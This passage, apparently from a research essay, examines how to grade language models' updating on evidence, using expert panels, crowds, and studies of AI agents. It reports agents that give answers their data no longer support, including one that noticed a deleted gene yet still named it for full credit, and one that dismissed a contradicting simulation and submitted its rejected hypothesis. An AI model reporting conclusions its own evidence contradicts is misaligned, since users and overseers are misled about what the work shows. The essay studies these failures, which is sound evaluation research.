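The comparison of sizes is also skewed because Yuan and colleagues first convert the crowd's probability with a formula that never gives more than 0.73. When the crowd's probability rises from 50% to 90%, the converted value rises only from 0.50 to 0.70. A model that made the same change as the crowd would seem to have moved twice as far as it should.

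Even without the conversion, comparing differences in probability would penalise a good update from a different prior, as it would for model D. Suppose the crowd's probability rises from 35% to 54%, as Abigail's did after the first revelation. A model that starts at 5% and treats the news as equally strong should rise only to about 10%, but the test would mark its update as 14 points too small.

All of these faults can be fixed, except perhaps the crowd's own errors. On Metaculus, about half of the observed frequencies fall within a 90% interval around perfect calibration. Yuan and colleagues call this record strong, but about 90% would fall within the interval if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. The research by Augenblick and Rabin described earlier also shows that people who forecast geopolitical events tended to change their forecasts too much, although a crowd's average may be steadier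 than its members' forecasts.

### Which errors average out

A reference can be useful without being exact. Suppose that several experts estimate the log-likelihood ratio of our patient's positive test, and that their estimates scatter around the true value of 1.50 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of two estimates then has a standard error of 0.71, and the average of 15 has a standard error of 0.26. Either average is precise enough to detect the error in model B's update, which was too large by 2.89. Model C's update was too small by 1.30, an error that 15 experts could detect reliably but two could not.

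With hundreds of questions, even two experts may be enough to show whether a model generally updates too far. They will set some reference updates too high and others too low, and these errors average out over many questions, as luck in the outcomes does.

Adding experts to a panel doesn't reduce a mistake they all share. In the pneumonia case described at the start, the 553 clinicians treated a positive result as almost twice as strong as the reference figures imply. If they had been the panel, they would have marked an update that matched those figures as too small by about 0.6 in log-odds. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes script concordance scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an outside standard, and the pneumonia case shows that the two can differ considerably.

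Calculated references have neither problem when their assumptions hold, and they take almost no work to use. Xu and colleagues' program marks each answer without human help, while *ER-Reason* needed several emergency physicians for 787 items. However, there are signs that results on such tasks don't carry over to ordinary evidence. Reasoning nearly closed the gap in ProteinWorld, but in *ER-Reason*, GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without reasoning and 0.676 with it. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that reasoning helps most when the strength of the evidence can be calculated.

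Crowds forecast elections and product launches, whose probabilities no program can calculate, but they don't forecast whether one patient has pneumonia.

The critics are therefore right that no single source covers most questions, but wrong that opinion can't be checked. A grader could mix some questions with known answers into those given to a panel. For example, emergency physicians could judge 250 findings, 50 of which have published error rates, without knowing which 50. If their estimates for those 50 were close to the published figures, the grader would have good reason to trust their estimates for similar findings among the other 200. If their estimates were consistently too high, as in the pneumonia case, the grader could correct for it. None of the studies here did this check, which would do more to settle the dispute than another benchmark with an unchecked panel.

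### When the model knows more than its graders

Checking the panel becomes more urgent as models improve. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd discusses a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. In the study's one direct comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 67% on emergency patients at triage, while two attending physicians scored between 50% and 55%. The gap was no longer statistically significant by admission, when more information was available, and allenlimd argues that other parts of the study overstate the AI's lead. But newer models have long since overtaken o1-preview. If a model diagnoses patients better than the physicians who grade it, the physicians are probably wrong in some of the cases where they disagree with it.

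Suppose a model has read a recent study showing that a newer version of our test gives false alarms in only 5% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio would be 18, and a positive result should raise the patient's probability of illness from 0.10 to 2/3. A panel that still assumed the old rate of 20% would expect a probability of 1/3 and mark the model down for overreacting by 1.39 in log-odds.

The grader could show the panel the model's reasons and see whether the panelists change their minds. Mehandru and colleagues did the reverse when they showed physicians' reasons to models. This would work well if the model could cite the study, but less well if it was merely persuasive, since experts can also be persuaded by bad arguments.

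Counting how many of the patients who test positive are ill is safer. A third will be if the panel is right, and two thirds if the model is right. By the earlier formula for separating two forecasters, the expected difference in their Brier scores reaches two standard errors with about 32 patients.

A grader can pool different events, since nobody can rerun Abigail's election 32 times. The panel, the crowd and the model would each estimate a likelihood ratio for each of several hundred news items on unrelated questions. The grader would apply each set of ratios to the same priors, wait for the outcomes, and compare the Brier scores. Because the priors are identical, any lasting difference must come from the ratios.

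The grader could instead score the models' own forecasts in this way. One advantage of a panel is that the grader has to check it only occasionally, and can then use it to grade many models on new evidence straight away. But if the check shows that a model's ratios produce better forecasts than the panel's, a disagreement between them no longer shows that the model is wrong, and the panel should stop grading that model on questions of that kind.

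## Does sound updating go with being right?

Reference updates take work to produce, so they are worth using only if they show graders something they can't learn from outcomes. Graders could score outcomes alone if the models that updated best were always the most accurate. But a doctor choosing between models would have little reason to care about good updating if it were unrelated to accuracy.

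Update grades cannot match accuracy perfectly, because in log-odds the error in a model's final answer is the error in its prior plus the error in its update. Suppose the two errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1.5 for priors and 0.5 for updates. The correlation between update error and final error is then only 0.32, even though better updating would improve the final answers on average. If the standard deviations were swapped, the correlation would be 0.95. A weak link between update grades and accuracy may therefore mean only that models differ mostly in their priors. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found something similar in forecasting, where allowing for the calibration of the priors substantially strengthened the link between updating and final skill.

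Decisive evidence also weakens the link between sound updating and being right. Suppose our patient has a biopsy result with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. A model that had wrongly lowered its probability to 0.01 would raise it to 0.99, and a model at 0.50 would rise to 0.9999. Both would give the right diagnosis, whatever mistakes they made earlier.

### Accurate without the data

Some AI agents answer questions about a dataset correctly without needing the dataset. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another with evidence for a different answer. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1,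 from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left", and received full credit on the benchmark.

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% with no data. After the researchers withdrew the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the credit. When the evidence pointed the other way, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs.

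Zhang and Li combine these tests into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts only if the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The table gives percentages for each agent.

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
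|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100 | Not tested | 67 | 39 |

Haiku, the least accurate agent, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. The two rankings tend to run in opposite directions, but with only six agents the tendency is not statistically significant.

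These results show that accuracy on this benchmark is a poor measure of whether an agent used the data. They are weaker evidence that the agents update badly. A reasoner who loses all the relevant evidence should return to its prior, and the agents' priors were right 83% of the time, so a sound reasoner that had to choose an answer would keep about as much credit as the 77% the agents kept. When the researchers added an option to call the data insufficient, agents running in Claude Code earned less than half as much credit on withdrawn evidence as before, and their accuracy on the original data did not change.

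A sound reasoner might also keep its answer when the data point the other way. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of the usual marker gene and thinks there is a 2% chance that a data file would wrongly point to the alternative. Reversed data then count against the usual gene by about 50 to 1, so the agent's probability should drop from 0.99 to 0.66, a fall of 3.9 in log-odds, but its answer would stay the same. This agent would fail on evidence-grounded accuracy but get full marks if graded on its update. An agent that stayed at 0.99 would fail on both measures.

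The table fits the idea that prior knowledge competes with the data. Among the five agents tested without data, those that knew more answers in advance followed reversed evidence less often, with only the two GPT models out of order. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data dropped from 87% to 27%, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had been able to read the data even before the names were replaced.

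It is less clear whether the agents gave their prior knowledge the right weight. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data, which suggests that the agents did not carefully weigh what they already knew against the data. But the agent reported that the data fully supported its answer in only 13% of those runs, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal, so some agents had evidently noticed a change that their answers did not show.

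Agents can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. On four invented genetics problems, where the Claude agents could answer little from memory, their answers changed with the data about as reliably as they agreed between repeated runs on the same data. Yet Opus was right only 42% of the time, Sonnet 17% and Haiku never. The result is weak evidence that Sonnet and Haiku update well, because their repeated runs agreed only 25% and 17% of the time, respectively.

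### Agents that leave results unused

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with evidence they collect themselves. Three models worked on tasks in eight areas of science, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of the agents' written records, and marked which led to which. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked.

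Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records, revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%, and never revised any hypothesis in 71%. In one case, an agent proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the real data showed three. The agent concluded that the compound was not an isopropyl ester, but then blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

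| Percentage of records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57 | 78 | 82 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three models, although it ignored evidence in the most records. A record counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, and Claude ran more tests. If each result has a 10% chance of going unused, the chance of leaving at least one unused is 41% for an agent with 5 results and 79% for an agent with 15. Claude also revised its hypotheses after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS, so it did best on that measure of evidence use.

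Some of this behaviour may also be harmless. An agent whose first hypothesis passes every test has no reason to revise it, and an agent following a standard procedure may not need every output. Agents ignored evidence most often on these procedural tasks (82% of records), where they also tended to succeed. The rate was 60% on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scoring outcomes cannot detect these failures. The isopropyl ester case partly supports this, since scoring the final answer would not show that the agent had noticed the contradiction and dismissed it. But the overall percentages combine successful and failed attempts, so they do not show how often an agent reached the right answer despite failing to use evidence. All three models are also well behind current ones.

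### Good diagnoses after poor lists

Medicine seems to provide a clearer case. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases in stages. The models first chose which diagnoses to consider, then which tests to run, and later gave a final diagnosis. They often failed more than 80% of the questions about which diagnoses to consider. But according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information.

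Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. A model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no wrong ones. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 82% of the time would get all eight right only 20% of the time. In the study's statistical analysis, which used a less strict measure of accuracy, models scored only 0.21 lower on questions about possible diagnoses than on questions about the final one. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off.

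Rao and colleagues' results show that a correct final diagnosis is poor evidence of good judgment earlier in the case. By the final stage, the model may have information as conclusive as a biopsy. They also say that clinicians preserve uncertainty while language models settle too early on one answer, but they tested no clinicians. Choosing an initial list of diagnoses is also closer to setting a prior than to updating one.

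### How often does a right answer hide a mistake?

Whether sound updating goes with being right depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for checking each step of a model's reasoning, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had relied on memory instead of the text it was given, or had corrected itself along the way.

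*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked more closely at 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. A grader who counted all 24 as lucky guesses would overstate the problem by a factor of twelve.

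The number of possible answers matters too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that sound reasoning and right answers almost always went together in maths, where a bad argument is unlikely to reach the right number. They went together far less often when models had to choose the better of two responses, since a random guess is right half the time. The question of whether a patient is ill also has only two possible answers.

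### Learning from a reasoner who is often wrong

Training experiments are a better test of cause and effect, because researchers can change how a model learns to use evidence and see whether its answers improve. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the work by van Steenkiste and Linzen mentioned earlier. A simulated user has hidden preferences about a flight's price, length, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It must work out the user's preferences from those choices.

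The researchers trained small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen to imitate one of two assistants. One assistant always recommended the right flight. The other used Bayes' rule to make its best guess from the choices so far. The Bayesian assistant was right only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, so the models that imitated it were trained on many wrong recommendations. The researchers then tested all the models on flights, hotels and shopping for real products, without further training. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. Random guessing on flights would get 33%.

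| Training | Flights (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37, 38, 37 | 37, 41, 36 | 54, 59, 43 |
| Imitating right answers | 61, 62, 53 | 53, 56, 48 | 61, 63, 66 |
| Imitating the Bayesian assistant | 76, 75, 68 | 66, 65, 59 | 73, 70, 69 |

The models trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers did better in all nine comparisons. The shopping results are the most impressive, because nobody had written a Bayesian solution for that task. Training directly on shopping still worked best, at 81% to 84%.

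Wrong answers alone do not explain the benefit. When Gemma imitated an assistant that gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, it scored 45%. A good prior does not fully explain the benefit either. Qiu and colleagues gave one Bayesian assistant a prior that was the opposite of Gemma's assumptions and did not match the simulated users. Gemma scored 66% after imitating that assistant, still higher than the 61% it scored after imitating right answers.

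This is the strongest evidence here that learning to use evidence well makes a model more accurate, but it is weaker evidence against scoring outcomes. The usual training method for imitation rewards a model with the log score, a proper scoring rule. If 60% of users with the same past choices want flight 2, a model trained on enough of their true choices should give flight 2 a probability of 0.60, as the Bayesian assistant would. The Bayesian assistant's choices may simply vary less at random than users' choices do, so that models trained on them learn faster. Qiu and colleagues report that more training examples brought no significant improvement, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, they did not compare their method with one that rewards calibrated confidence, such as RLCR.

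When 500 real people acted as users, the untrained models did well from the start and never improved. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a model could often be right without learning anything about the user. The Bayesian-trained models did improve over the rounds and beat the models trained to imitate right answers, but only some beat the untrained models.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied two of the trained Gemma models. The model trained to imitate an exact Bayesian matched its recommendations 84% of the time, and the model trained on right answers matched them 69% of the time. The researchers then used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user and put those beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose to 86% and 78%. The gap between the models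 shrank from 15 points to 8, which suggests that about half of it came from the second model's worse beliefs and the rest from its failure to act on them.

The researchers also altered the beliefs inside each model. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations usually changed or stayed the same as they should have, scoring 77%, where chance is about 50%. The other model scored 52%. A grader who looked only at that model's recommendations would have underrated its beliefs.

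### Skills that do not carry over

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post about research from an Anthropic fellowship programme, reports more discouraging results. It lists seven failures of truth-seeking, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs and hiding confusion, and offers potentially useful measures for six of them. Training a model to do better on one measure rarely helped it on another. In about half of the tests outside the training conditions, the training didn't help or made the model do worse.

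The post also reports that rewarding a model with its Brier score significantly improved its forecasts, but training on the other measures did not. The post's statement that no training setup improved accuracy on forecasting questions refers only to the comparison across measures, where researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another.

The lack of transfer had at least one large exception. When the researchers rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations that people had raised in answers to open-ended questions, its results improved greatly on both different subjects and different measures. The model also began to write forecasting-style reports with explicit probabilities, although the training did not require them. Adding Brier-score training afterwards worked poorly.

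These results are not clear evidence that sound updating is separate from accuracy, because the post also found zero correlation between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in judging academic papers. If accuracy in one subject does not predict accuracy in another, the failure of update training to carry over between subjects tells us little about updating in particular. The zero correlation may also reflect a narrow comparison. Each data point was a different system prompt, averaged over about ten models, and forecasting Brier scores ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts. The post describes the study as a first step that readers should not treat as conclusive.

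### A missed skill or a separate trait?

On this evidence, update grades may measure a skill that outcomes don't reveal, or they may measure a separate trait that doesn't affect how accurate a model is.

The case for treating sound updating as a separate trait from accuracy rests largely on rankings that disagree. Haiku, for example, ranked last for accuracy and first for evidence use. But a trait should be fairly stable, and the same agents followed reversed evidence far more often when the gene names were hidden. Their use of evidence depended on how much they thought they already knew. The lack of transfer in the truth-seeking study is also only indirect evidence of a separate trait, because most of the study's measures are unrelated to the size of an update.

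The gene and flight experiments fit better with the view that scoring outcomes misses a skill. The Claude agents answered 83% of the gene questions correctly without any data, and the untrained models recommended flights well to people with ordinary tastes. In both cases the weakness appears when the prior stops working, as it did when the untrained models faced simulated users with unusual preferences. Grading updates might reveal this weakness in advance, but scoring outcomes should also reveal it on unfamiliar questions with many independent outcomes.

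An agent's forecasts can improve even when its updates are unsound. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 during its research on 229 questions. Its updates helped on average, but they could still have been consistently too small or too large. The link that He and colleagues found between entrenched beliefs and worse forecasts is more relevant, but it held for only one kind of question.

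A direct test would begin with invented diseases, so no model could rely on memory. Researchers would give about 20 models the same prior for each patient and a test result with known error rates. They would grade each update against the reference and score it against whether the patient was ill. Then they would give the same models a second set of questions, such as news forecasts, with a common starting probability and the same articles. Finally, they would check whether the update grades from the first set predict Brier scores on the second set better than the first set's Brier scores do.

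If the update grades improve the prediction of a model's accuracy, they contain information that the outcomes don't. If they add nothing, graders can use outcomes alone. If a model's update grades are stable across subjects but never predict its accuracy, they measure a trait separate from accuracy.

The second set would need care. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* recommends hiding outcomes from whoever prepares the evidence, accounting for the starting probability, and allowing for how much room a forecast has to move. Z is based on the last of these, although grading in log-odds also avoids penalising a forecast for starting near 0 or 1.

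More capable models may do better on everything, so the researchers should also train three copies of one model on the same invented cases. They would reward one copy for matching the reference update, another for its Brier score against the outcome, and the third for matching reference updates shuffled between cases. The third copy is there to check that any benefit came from correct updates and not just from practice at updating.

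All three would then answer new questions on other subjects, with names shown and with names hidden. Suppose the copy trained on updates gave the true probabilities for events near 50%, and the copy trained on outcomes was off by 0.10. By the earlier formula, the expected difference in their Brier scores would reach two standard errors after 400 independent questions. To be nearly sure of detecting it, a researcher would need about 1,600. If the two copies did equally well, the Brier reward would be the better choice, because it needs no reference update.
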